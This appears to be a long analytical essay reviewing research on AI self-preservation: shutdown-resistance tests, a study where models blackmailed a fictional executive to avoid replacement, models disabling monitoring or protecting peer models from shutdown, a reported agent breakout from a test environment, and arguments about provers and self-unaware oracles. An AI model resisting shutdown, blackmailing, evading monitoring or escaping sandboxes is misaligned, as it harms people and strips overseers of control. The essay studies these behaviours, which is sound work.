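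Framing had a larger effect. Calling the new system a competitor raised the rate by about 5 points in the three models that Migliarini and colleagues tested this way, and describing it as a fine-tuned version of the current system lowered the rate by 9 to 18 points. A reasoner might accept a successor that shared its aims, so the drop fits both explanations. Overall, though, the results look most like imitation of an employee defending his own job. Some prompts even included an instruction to speak as the system they described.

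More reasoning reduced the bias. gpt-oss-20b scored 70% on its lowest reasoning setting and 38% on its highest. If the bias came from models reasoning about their own survival, we would expect more reasoning to increase it. However, the models might have used the extra reasoning to recognise the test and behave well. Migliarini and colleagues checked this in two models by altering their internal states to suppress recognition of the test, and the self-preservation rate didn't rise in either. They couldn't apply this check to Claude Haiku 4.5, where a search found remarks about self-interest and conflicts of interest in 43% of outputs.

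A low rate of self-preference is also hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its own side both times in 4% of decisions but the other side both times in 24%, so its role may well have influenced it in the opposite direction. When the prompts used the real names and published scores of commercial models, it agreed to be replaced by almost any challenger, including GPT-5, which had a lower listed score on the science test. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its own successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. Migliarini and colleagues can't tell whether this preference for a model's own family comes from text about product lines in the training data or from deliberate training.

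### A shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, tested something closer to an actual shutdown. They gave models a series of maths problems, and partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, reports a total of more than 100,000 trials on 13 models.

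*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad) reviews these results. The three most capable models in the study, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's message told them to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the instruction was clearer, and in 2% when it gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Mao reports higher rates, up to 97%, under explicit instructions not to interfere, and *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) puts Grok 4 at about 90% even under the strengthened instruction. These figures may come from different conditions, because Palisade also varied whether the instruction appeared in the user's message or in the system prompt, where developers set general rules.

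Chin adds, without giving a rate, that models resisted shutdown more when Palisade told them they would never run again. The shutdown interrupts the maths in the same way whether or not anyone restarts the model later, so persistence in the task doesn't explain the increase, but imitation or a concern with survival might.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda argued that the models' behavior was mostly due to unclear instructions. The user had asked for answers to all the problems but had also set up a shutdown that made this impossible. Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter measure, which counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even an attempt to hand in the answers early.

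| What the model was facing | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown during the maths, no advance instruction | 7% |
| The same, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| The same, with shutdown given priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown after the maths, original instructions | 100% |

The last three results also held for o3 and o4-mini. The instruction that produced full compliance also explained how to comply, because Gemini had sometimes stopped responding, believing this was what the user wanted.

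In the last row, which bears most directly on the rival explanations, no model tried to avoid the coming shutdown once the work was done. Both persistence and reasoning from the aim of finishing the maths predict this result. It is evidence against a strong general urge to survive, whatever its source. The "never run again" result is compatible with that evidence if a threat to the model affects its behaviour only while it has a task to finish and there is some doubt about which instruction takes priority.

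It is also unclear whether the models believed the scenario was real. After failing to comply, Gemini raised the possibility in 33% of cases that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. When it had been instructed to comply, it failed less often, but it raised this possibility after 89% of those failures.

Palisade's interpretation is closer to DeepMind's than the dispute suggests. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* says that the tests were meant to find out whether models would resist "in order to continue pursuing their goals", and that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks. Chin reports that Palisade suggests training on maths and code, which rewards correct final answers, teaches models to work around obstacles. That would be conduct by selection, though training would have selected a general habit of getting past obstacles. The two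 groups differ more over whether clear instructions stop the resistance. Models still sometimes resisted under Palisade's clarified prompts, and DeepMind confirmed that those prompts worked less well than its own. Palisade also accepts that most behavioural experiments are existence proofs, which show that a model *can* do something under certain conditions but reveal little about when or why it does.

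In the discussion under DeepMind's study, a critic disputed that ambiguity explained the results. The critic argued that a model may correctly infer that staying on would help with its goals but give more weight to an explicit instruction. Clearer instructions would then outweigh the reasoning without removing it. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing narrow instrumental convergence, where a model infers that a particular shutdown would stop it from completing its current task, from general instrumental convergence, where training has left it with a tendency to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The researcher thought narrow convergence and instruction-following were enough to explain the results. The critic answered that the classic argument requires only the narrow kind, because the same reasoning is available for one task after another.

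The critic seems right about the argument, but the behaviour may involve even less than narrow convergence. The thought "this shutdown will stop me from finishing" already applies a fact to oneself. A model could resist shutdown with only the thought "the problems will stop coming", which doesn't mention any agent. One test would be to promise the model that a copy of it will answer the remaining problems. If it resists in order to get the problems solved, it should now accept the shutdown, just as the delivery robot accepted the beam once a colleague was there to take over the parcel. If it has only a habit of continuing, the promise gives it no reason to stop.

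Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too unless somebody intervenes. He denies that this gives much support to the claim that systems will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's evidence comes from a single task in a single study, and the task involved no significant harm. Once the instructions were explicit, one of the 13 models accounted for most of the resistance. DeepMind's clearer wording eliminated the resistance in the models DeepMind tested.

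His points about harm and scope are good. The other two are weaker. DeepMind didn't test Grok 4, the model for which explicit instructions had worked worst, and it isn't very reassuring that the resistance was concentrated in a few models if those were the most capable ones.

The effect of instructions also bears on a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad discusses in the same paper. Thornley's agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make it less likely that someone presses it, or try to press it. He proves that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens if the button stays unpressed will reliably act to prevent it from being pressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad responds with the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops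 it when asked. The dog would rather eat it, but the request changes its preference. A model that continues by default, but stops when the prompt gives shutdown priority, behaves much like the dog.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published a study that gave models a harmful way to avoid replacement. In the set-up Chin describes, each of 16 models worked as an assistant with access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that an executive planned to shut the assistant down later that day and was having an affair. Lynch and colleagues had deliberately removed less harmful ways to avoid replacement. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, according to Mao. An instruction not to blackmail anyone reduced the behaviour but did not stop it.

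In many of the scenarios, the model faced replacement and the company was also abandoning the model's assigned goal. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* notes that the threat of replacement alone was sometimes enough, which persistence in an assigned goal doesn't explain. But the wording of the goal seems to have mattered a great deal. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes work published by Google DeepMind in March 2026 that traced earlier findings of this kind largely to prompts that stressed the goal's importance. Without such language, self-preserving scheming and sabotage fell to almost nothing. Chin reports a similar pattern for OpenAI's o1 in 2024. It tried to disable its monitoring in about 5% of tests when the prompt strongly emphasized a goal, and in less than 1% otherwise.

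Removing a sentence about the importance of the task nearly eliminated the behaviour. Mao argues that current models don't derive survival from their goals at all, and most likely absorbed self-preservation as a pattern from human writing, but it is unclear why that alone would produce this result. The result fits better with reasoning from an aim, or with persistence. In either case, the prompt had supplied both the aim and the model's identity.

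Chin also reports that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its written reasoning treated the scenario as real than when it treated it as a test. If believing the scenario was real caused the difference, low blackmail rates in models that often recognise tests may be misleading. But the experimenters didn't control which runs produced that belief, and whatever led Claude to believe the scenario might also have made it more willing to attempt blackmail. To find out, experimenters would have to control the belief.

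The rates in the original study are no longer typical of Claude. In May 2026, according to Chin, Anthropic reported that training on examples of safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI had cut the blackmail rate in its test from 65% to 19%. Recent Claude models score at or close to zero. The use of stories fits the explanation that models imitate behaviour they read about, and Tice and colleagues found a similar effect with documents about good conduct. But stories that come with principles might also change the premises a model reasons from. Anthropic has since found other bad behaviour in agents, including secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. Chin attributes this to the same underlying motive, which seems doubtful because helping with a fraud does nothing to keep the model running.

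### When another system is at stake

Experimenters can also threaten a different model instead of the one being tested. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) had models grade another model's work, or manage the files that stored that model, where doing the job properly would lead to its shutdown. They didn't ask the models to protect it, and only told them how well the two had worked together. All eight models sometimes acted to protect the other one, and did so more for a cooperative partner than for an uncooperative one.

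Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7% of trials, according to Kahn. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) reports that the model interfered with its own shutdown in only 2.3% of trials when no other model was present, but in nearly 100% when a partner was present. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of self-protection likewise rose from 1% to 31%. Gemini 3 Flash explained in its reasoning that if it were gone, the other model would "lose its partner".

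An argument that starts with the model's own aim and ends with its own survival doesn't easily explain this pattern, because it applies equally when the model is alone, and these two models hardly resisted then. Persistence doesn't explain it either, because the models neglected the task they had, and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts did not stress any goal. Imitation of loyalty between colleagues fits better. Fortune (2026) quotes another suggestion from the researchers, "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved as though it had something like this when it openly refused to carry out the task, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. The researchers don't claim to know the mechanism, and Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) uses "peer-preservation"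 to describe the behaviour without implying genuine intent.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication from later in 2026, confirmed the direction of the effect in five models, but the sizes are less certain. For Gemini 3 Flash, the new rates differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they re-ran that model with their own unchanged set-up. The contrast between 2.3% and nearly 100% may therefore not hold for the current version of Gemini 3 Flash.

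The replication also replaced the threatened model with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade, keeping the history of collaboration the same. Across four models, the rate of misconduct did not differ significantly between the human and AI conditions. With 50 runs in each condition, a single comparison could easily miss a difference of less than about 20 percentage points, but there was no sign of a special loyalty among AI systems.

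The replication also examined the written reasoning of a newer model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In most runs where Kimi K3 protected the other model's files, its reasoning mentioned the conflict with its instructions and included a justification, so the model had not misunderstood the task. Longer reasoning made protection more common in Gemini 3 Flash and less common in GPT-5.2 and the older Kimi K2.5, but had no consistent effect in Kimi K3.

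If models protect a human colleague about as readily as an AI one, some apparent self-preservation may be concern for whoever the text puts in danger. When the prompt says "you", that concern would extend to the model's own character, even if the model never reasoned that it must survive to achieve an aim. The role-swap experiment can't rule this out, because it also changes which party the prompt addresses as "you". A better test would put the model, another model and a person in the same danger, with the same history and instructions. If the model protected all three equally, we would have no reason to think it acted because it was the system at stake.

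## Would a mathematics system that proves the theorem do anything with it?

The language models in these experiments had learned from human writing, and a prompt told them which system they were. A prover, a program that searches for proofs, might have neither advantage. Suppose one is trained only on formal mathematics and receives problems only in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It has never received a sentence of English. Someone gives it the power-seeking theorem, and it finds a proof.

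A search found no machine-checked proof of any power-seeking theorem, so this one would probably be new. Much of the groundwork exists, and the main missing piece is the counting argument. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (Chevallier and Fleuriot, 2021) defines finite MDPs with rewards in Isabelle, a system similar to Lean, and proves that an optimal policy exists when the discount factor is below 1. *CertRL* (2020) covers related material in a third system, Coq.

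That argument is short. Take two separate sets of end states, X and Y, with Y at least as large as X, and any list of rewards. X beats Y if the highest reward in X is greater than the highest in Y. Then, over all the orders in which one can assign the rewards to the states:

number of orders in which X beats Y ≤ number of orders in which Y beats X

The proof swaps rewards between the two sets, as in the small building, where X contains only "off" and Y contains the two rooms. The inequality has no terms for an agent, a machine or a shutdown; people add those words when they explain it.

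### What the prover has

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a real prover whose search closely follows that of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's best-known system of this kind. At each point the prover receives a proof state, which lists the goals it still has to prove, and its action is a proof step. Lean carries out the step and returns the remaining goals. For example, a step that starts an induction leaves a base case and an inductive case to prove separately. The attempt succeeds when no goals are left and fails if the search uses up its budget first. The largest budget the paper reports is 512 rounds of search.

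The prover is therefore itself a policy in a decision process, though not quite an MDP, since one action can lead to several states at once. But the obvious terminal state in this process is a finished proof, which is the prover's goal, so avoiding terminal states would keep it from finishing any proof. The prover's reward is minus the depth of the proof, so each extra layer lowers the reward by one.

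Reaching the end of the search budget resembles shutdown for this system. The network's input contains the current goals and a marker for whether to output a proof step or an estimate of the remaining depth, but no clock or count of rounds. The training data doesn't show the limit either, because Kripner and Straka store only successful proofs. The limit still shapes the network, but only through selection, because proofs that take too long to find are missing from the data.

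Of the four premises a plan would require, this prover has only the general theorem, and only as an entry in its library. When a goal matches the theorem, the prover can use the theorem to prove that goal or reduce it to simpler ones. The theorem has no other influence on the search.

The prover lacks the premise about the structure of its situation, because no proof goal describes its own search. That premise would also be partly false if every attempt gets 512 rounds, because no proof step could postpone the end and the prover would have no option that corresponds to avoiding shutdown.

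The premise about identity is missing too. A mathematician might call one of the variables "agent", but Kripner and Straka randomly rename such variables during training, so the network learns to treat "agent" much like "x" or "h7". Readers can easily mistake the explanation of a formal result for its content. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), a Lean proof of a classic theorem about rational preferences, includes a definition with the comment "The AI avoids catastrophic outcomes", but Lean ignores comments when it checks a proof. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) presents a model of human oversight of AI, but its seventeen machine-checked theorems are about ordered sets and functions on them, and the connection to oversight is made in the surrounding prose.

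It is less clear whether the prover has an aim. It estimates how deep the rest of a proof will be and uses these estimates to guide its search, so one could say that it aims at short proofs. But the estimates measure only depth, and no depth represents an attempt that somebody stops halfway. So even if this counts as an aim, the prover doesn't represent shutdown as something that would frustrate that aim.

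### What could supply the missing premises?

The simplest addition is a clock. Suppose one goal is left. A powerful step takes 30 seconds and succeeds 60% of the time, while simple steps take 5 seconds each and succeed 10% of the time. With 30 seconds left, the powerful step is the better choice, since six simple steps together have only a 47% chance. With 20 seconds left, the powerful step can't finish, but four simple steps have a 34% chance. A prover that receives the remaining time as an input can learn to switch. It then has the first two items the warehouse robot needed, namely the effects of its outputs and a transition after which no reward comes.

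If one of the available steps raises the time limit, training will also make that step more common, because attempts that include it succeed more often. This selection would lead the prover to acquire resources and delay its own end without using the theorem in its library.

Selection can also favour outputs that succeed only because of a software flaw. Kripner and Straka found invalid proofs that the interface between their program and Lean accepted. Training that rewarded such proofs would make a prover more likely to produce them, even though the prover would represent neither the interface nor the people it was misleading. Kripner and Straka therefore recheck every proof as a separate Lean file.

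Another possible source is a problem about the prover's own code. Lean is written in Lean (de Moura (2026), in *Lean*), so a Lean problem can describe the program that checks the proofs, and it could also describe the prover. A problem might ask for a proof that program P returns nothing once its counter reaches zero, where P is the prover. If the prover finds the proof, it stores a new fact about P. The robot that read about Unit 7 was in a similar position, but it could at least suspect that it was Unit 7. The prover cannot, because its goals contain only mathematical terms, and none of them stands for "the program now working on this goal".

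Its builders can make that connection for it. The agent in *Embedded Agency* that chose between $5 and $10 was a prover with an added rule to look for proofs about its own output and act on what it found. We could add a similar rule here: for each available command, look for a proof that P's computer stays on if P outputs it, and output the first command with such a proof. Given an accurate description of the computer, the system would now avoid shutdown, although the network that searches for proofs is unchanged. The rule identifies the system with P and gives it the aim of keeping its computer on. We therefore can't tell whether a system is inert by examining its prover alone.

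Feedback across attempts is not enough for a prover to reason about its situation. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof can train further on a single hard problem and variants of it, so what it learns from one attempt affects the next. But it learns through small adjustments to the network, which is again a form of selection. To reason about its situation, the prover would need a log it could read, with entries such as "attempt 3 stopped after 60 seconds". A good reasoner could infer from the log that there is a time limit. If it recognised the proofs in the log as ones it would have written, it might even infer that the log was about a program like itself. Training that rewards only proofs does little to encourage either inference unless it helps the prover choose the next step.

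The problems can also contain clues about who is asking. A human mathematician who received twenty problems in a row about relays in a power controller would learn a good deal about the client. The formal prover might come to represent some of this information, because competition problems and safety checks on software tend to need different methods. That would tell it where problems come from, but a definition of a power controller doesn't indicate that the controller exists, let alone that the prover's own computer depends on it.

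### How real provers are trained

NanoProof is fairly close to this imaginary prover. Kripner and Straka describe its training as starting from scratch, but the first stage used 10 billion tokens of text about mathematics and code. The network then learned from 258,000 human-written proof steps, and finally practised on about 97,000 problems that other software had translated into Lean. Text about code probably includes some text about machine learning, so NanoProof's training text may have briefly mentioned programs like it.

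AlphaProof learned on a far larger scale, from about 80 million problems translated automatically into Lean, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*. Together with a separate geometry system, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (Google DeepMind, 2024), after experts had translated them by hand (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *From Solvers to Research*). NanoProof used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power, so it is far weaker, but the two systems search in much the same way.

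Most of the strongest provers since then have started from large language models. On MiniF2F, a standard problem set, NanoProof solves 50.8%, while the reported scores for Goedel-Prover-V2 and Seed-Prover, both built on language models, are 88.1% and 99.6%. BFS-Prover started from the language model Qwen2.5, whose original training used about a thousand times as much computing as all of NanoProof. Kripner and Straka point out that outsiders can't check such training text for leaked test problems. Outsiders also can't check what it includes about AI systems.

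Newer provers also use tools. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5, whose training included calling tools, solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for university students. AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. A prover of this kind may well have been trained on text about shutdown before it was trained on Lean proofs. It is an open question whether that text could still affect its choice of proof steps after long training on Lean.

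AI systems no longer need special training to prove theorems. De Moura describes a general-purpose AI system without such training that translated a widely used compression program into Lean and proved the result correct. OpenAI had already reported in 2025 that what it called a general-purpose reasoning model achieved a gold-medal score at the Olympiad. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold*, an OpenAI researcher said the same reinforcement learning system had also helped to train ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users.

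In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from what it called "an internal frontier model", after giving the model about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. OpenAI has not named the model or published the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. We therefore can't say exactly what information the model has about itself. But if it resembles OpenAI's other general models, it was trained on a great deal of text about AI and trained to describe itself as an AI system.

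A model like this already knows about AI systems before it proves the theorem. It has probably read the power-seeking theorem, or at least the informal argument, so proving it again adds almost nothing to what it knows. It also has some basis for taking statements about AI systems to be about itself. But during an ordinary mathematics problem it has no reason to think that its continued operation depends on the answer, and perhaps no aim that shutdown would frustrate. It might remark in its reasoning that the theorem covers systems like itself and then finish the proof.

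The same kind of model could be in a very different position when it works as an agent with tools. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The incident was unrelated to the power-seeking theorem, but it shows that such agents' outputs can have effects far outside a proof file.

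### Who can use the proof?

An inert system can still produce something dangerous. Suppose an engineer asks the purely formal prover whether any sequence of commands would stop a robot's off button from working. The most direct way to prove that one exists is to write it down, so the prover returns a list of twelve commands. The prover has no use for the list, but people can act on it without believing that they are the robot. The engineer can use it to repair the robot, and a saboteur can use it to disable the button.

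A program that controls the robot could use the list too. If its goal is to protect itself, it has to recognise that its own commands move the robot in the proof. If its goal is only to protect the robot, or if it is following a saboteur's instructions, it just needs to know where to send the commands. Similarly, the language models that protected a partner's files didn't have to identify with the partner.

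The power-seeking theorem is much less useful to a reader than those twelve commands, because it doesn't describe any particular machine. A machine-checked proof also wouldn't settle the main dispute, because critics such as Thorstad mostly question what the theorem implies about real systems, which Lean can't check.

A valid proof can lead to harm if someone misreads it, even when no system involved wants anything. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) notes that people have to judge whether a formal statement captures the intended meaning, because there is in general no automatic way to check. Suppose the engineer's definitions assume that the off button is pressed only between commands. The prover correctly proves that, under those definitions, the button always works. The engineer installs the button, but the real robot ignores it while moving and doesn't stop.

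Mathematicians now have to read many machine-written proofs with this in mind. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release had a formal version at the time. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

Some readers of proofs are machines. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of an earlier set of results. An internal version of Astra found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then put them into Lean. When one general model does all this work, it makes little difference that a proof is inert while the model is writing it, because the same model may read the proof again later, when it has tools and has been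 told which system it is.

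## Can a capable system be kept from locating itself?

Developers could try to stop a system from applying the theorem to itself by building it to know a great deal about the world without connecting any of that knowledge to itself. Steven Byrnes proposed this in July 2019 in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*. An oracle here is a system that only answers questions.

### An oracle with no "me"

Byrnes's oracle builds a model of the world by learning to predict hidden parts of a huge body of data, such as everything on the internet. The model may cover chemistry, cities and human motives in detail, but it has no special mark for the system itself, its parts or its effects. It represents computers as ordinary objects, and one of them may be the computer the oracle runs on.

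Because this model has no concept of being asked for advice, users rely on a simple program that searches it for the least improbable scenario in which, for example, somebody finds a cure for cancer within ten years. The answer might describe a university scientist who combines immune therapy X with blood therapy Y, and people could then try the combination. The search picks the scenario for its probability, regardless of what readers will do with it. A scenario could still omit an important detail, such as a plague that the therapy later causes, so Byrnes suggests follow-up questions about side effects. He expects the answers to be sometimes wrong but never manipulative.

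Byrnes argues by analogy with Hume's claim that facts about what is never imply what ought to be. No amount of third-person information, he says, yields a first-person perspective, so the model won't acquire a "me". The oracle could read about a project to build a self-unaware oracle and understand every word, but it couldn't think "maybe they're talking about me", because its model contains nothing that "me" could refer to. Lewis's example of the two gods supports the same logical point.

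Training, however, keeps whatever improves prediction, whether or not it follows logically from the data. Byrnes ran into this problem with his first example. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method behind AIXI, weighs every possible program by its length. Byrnes imagined a computer of unlimited power using this method to find the best predictor of the internet, and wrote that the resulting world-model would not contain the statement "I am a hypercomputer running Solomonoff Induction". He later added a correction, saying that the hypercomputer only selects a predictive program, so what matters is whether that program has a concept of itself. He no longer thought the answer was obvious.

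A commenter had pointed out that the example was also unrepresentative, because Solomonoff induction, like AIXI, can't appear among its own hypotheses. A neural network isn't limited in this way. Byrnes replied that exact copies didn't matter, since people don't have perfect models of themselves either. He wanted to exclude even a vague belief such as "I'm probably running on some hardware somewhere", because a system with that belief could search the news for AI projects to find out which hardware it was running on.

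Another commenter doubted that the concept of "me" was what mattered. An agent chooses actions by their predicted consequences, so its model needs a free parameter that it can set to each available action to see what follows. Storing the sentence "I am running on this specific computer" in an oracle's memory wouldn't create that parameter, and a system that chooses its text by the predicted effects is an agent even without that sentence. This seems right, and it fits the planner that steered around the light beam without any concept of itself. If so, the oracle's safety depends more on how it selects answers than on what it believes about itself. Byrnes found the suggestion reasonable but was unsure what might happen if the process that builds the model included itself in the model.

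### Keeping self-knowledge out

One critic agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but objected that "we have no idea how to do this". To learn that its decisions affect the world, a system needs to know both what it is doing (such as writing a 0 into a certain register) and what happens as a result (such as programmers reading the register and changing their behaviour). Developers could try to withhold either kind of information.

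A second critic suggested hiding results from the system by removing everything it had influenced from its data, but had little hope that this would work. The critic had worked for a company that removed customers' personal details from its advertising data. The data then met the legal standard for export to Europe, but the company later found that it could still narrow a record down to about three people. Traces of an AI system in the world's text would probably be at least as hard to remove.

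Byrnes preferred to withhold information about the system's own activity. Programmers would flag some variables as knowledge about the world and others as knowledge about the system, and a formal check would prove that the two never mix. This might work in hand-written software, where somebody decided what each variable means, but nobody has labelled the numbers in a trained network this way. Byrnes also described a toy design that avoids this problem, though he acknowledged that it was unrealistic. Its builders list a vast number of possible world-models, none with a mark for "me", and a controller adjusts the probability of each one as data arrives.

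A system could also learn about itself through physical side channels. If a 1 takes longer to read from memory than a 0, and the predictor has access to timings, it will use them. Software can also contain race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first, and therefore on the state of the hardware. Byrnes thought ordinary security practices could close such leaks. He is probably right that a single leak does little harm, since noticing slow memory is far from understanding an off switch. But a guarantee that the system knows nothing about itself would require closing every leak.

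Byrnes and his critics also disagreed about whether self-knowledge would arise without anyone training for it. John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) questioned the assumption that a good predictor would become aware of itself. In the later discussion, Maxwell said he knew of no learning algorithm that had spontaneously begun to introspect, even among those already superhuman in some respects. Byrnes thought that a system that knew it could affect the world and was good at finding patterns would eventually notice that its own processing resembled other people's thinking, much as physicists noticed that planets and apples fall in the same way. He concluded that developers had to keep self-awareness out from the start. Language models can now describe some of their own trained traits. This slightly favours Byrnes, but their assistant training also taught them to talk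 about themselves.

Byrnes gave up the requirement within weeks. In his next post on the subject, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, he called it "entirely unnecessary" and thought it might produce a worse world-model, since it seems useful for a system to know how it came to believe something. He relied instead on developers choosing the data and its order in advance, freezing the model after training, and asking it only about worlds without advanced AI. He later lost his enthusiasm for that approach too, and in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* he wrote of the original proposal, "That wasn't a great post".

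### When the oracle reads about itself

Suppose the cure for cancer works, and newspapers report on the oracle in Mexico that found it. If the system keeps reading, its world-model will soon include that oracle, perhaps even its source code. Byrnes accepted this and expected the system to predict the oracle as it would anything else, though imperfectly, since it can't contain a complete model of itself. If it were then asked for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, it might describe scientists in Mexico who learn of a treatment from their oracle.

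The answer now depends on what the model predicts an oracle would say. If the model represents the oracle in Mexico as manipulative, the most probable scenario may include manipulative advice. The model could learn this error from its training text, which contains many stories about scheming machines, and such stories do affect how language models expect an AI to behave. Byrnes considered the error bizarrely specific and thought it would have no source.

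The same danger arises with other AI systems. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats large language models as predictors that people can steer by choosing what to condition on, and warns about cases in which the model predicts what another AI would write. If an AI is the most likely author of a medical paper from 2040, a good predictor asked for that paper will imitate an AI. If that AI has harmful aims, the text may serve them, even though the predictor has no aims and has never located itself.

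Byrnes's precaution was to ask for a cure found by people who have no access to AI oracles, which limits what the oracle can be used for. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, note that a world without AI might still produce useful alignment research, but not good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI.

The critics also argued that a predictor often does better if it knows that it affects the world. Suppose an oracle forecasts a traffic jam on a bridge, and the drivers who read the forecast take the tunnel instead. The forecast will be wrong unless the oracle allows for its readers' reactions. It could gain some accuracy without recognising the forecasts as its own, by learning that drivers follow the forecasts of a certain system in Mexico and that this system usually predicts jams on Fridays. But it would do better still if it knew that today's forecast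 from Mexico was the answer it was about to give. Pressure for accuracy therefore favours self-location here, at least when the training data includes the effects of the oracle's own answers.

### Predictions that make themselves true

*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that somehow brings about its own truth. Rubi and Johannes give the example of a highly trusted oracle that forecasts share prices. People buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, which moves prices as predicted. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle should give.

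A bank example shows why the choice could be dangerous. Suppose depositors leave their money in the bank as long as the oracle puts the bank's risk of failure below 20%, and the bank then fails 5% of the time. If the oracle announces a risk of 20% or more, they withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. Forecasts of 5% and 99% are therefore both correct once announced. A standard score for a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it doesn't. A correct forecast of p has an average squared error of p × (1 − p), which is 0.048 for 5% and 0.010 for 99%. An oracle that knew how depositors would respond and chose its forecast to minimise this error would announce 99% and cause a bank run.

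This oracle's incentive comes only from its accuracy score and its knowledge of what its answers cause. It has no wish to harm the bank and no aim that involves survival. Rubi and Johannes worry about the same incentive on a larger scale, because life is chaotic and the most predictable worlds may be ones where nobody is left alive. They therefore want a "consequence-blind" oracle, which ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing what to predict.

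An oracle can be consequence-blind because it fails to locate itself. Rubi and Johannes describe an oracle with an accurate model of the world, including the system it runs on, that doesn't realise this system is the one making the prediction. In the bank example, it would predict what depositors will do by first predicting what the oracle in Mexico will announce. This is safer in one respect, because nothing makes the oracle prefer 99% for the sake of a better score. But it could still forecast 99%, because predicting the announcement requires it to model a system that is modelling a system like itself, and that calculation can settle on either forecast.

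How developers train the oracle also matters. Suppose they try a thousand versions at random, let each one publish forecasts in a different town, and keep the most accurate. The versions that announce 99% and ruin their banks will win, even if none of them represents its own influence, so this is conduct by selection. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network slightly after each error, needn't have this effect. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Byrnes argued that each adjustment only makes the network more likely to have been right about existing data, and so doesn't reward it for making future data easier to predict. He later noted that he was less confident of this.

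His argument is stronger if developers fix all the data in advance, as he required. If they keep training on events that the forecasts have influenced, the result depends on the oracle's initial forecast. If it starts at 10%, few banks fail and the forecast moves towards 5%. If it starts at 30%, nearly every bank fails and the forecast moves towards 99%. Gradient descent isn't biased towards or away from the worse outcome in this example.

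The usual remedy is to keep a small, randomly chosen share of forecasts secret until the outcome is known, and to train the oracle only on those. It then learns to predict what would happen if nobody read its forecast, which for the bank is 5%. Rubi and Johannes point out that this training is slow and expensive, and that operators who want a hidden answer may rephrase the question and ask again. The method can also fail if there are two oracles. Suppose each predicts as though its own forecast were secret but accounts for people reading the other's. If one forecasts 99%, depositors withdraw their money, and 99% becomes the right answer for the other too.

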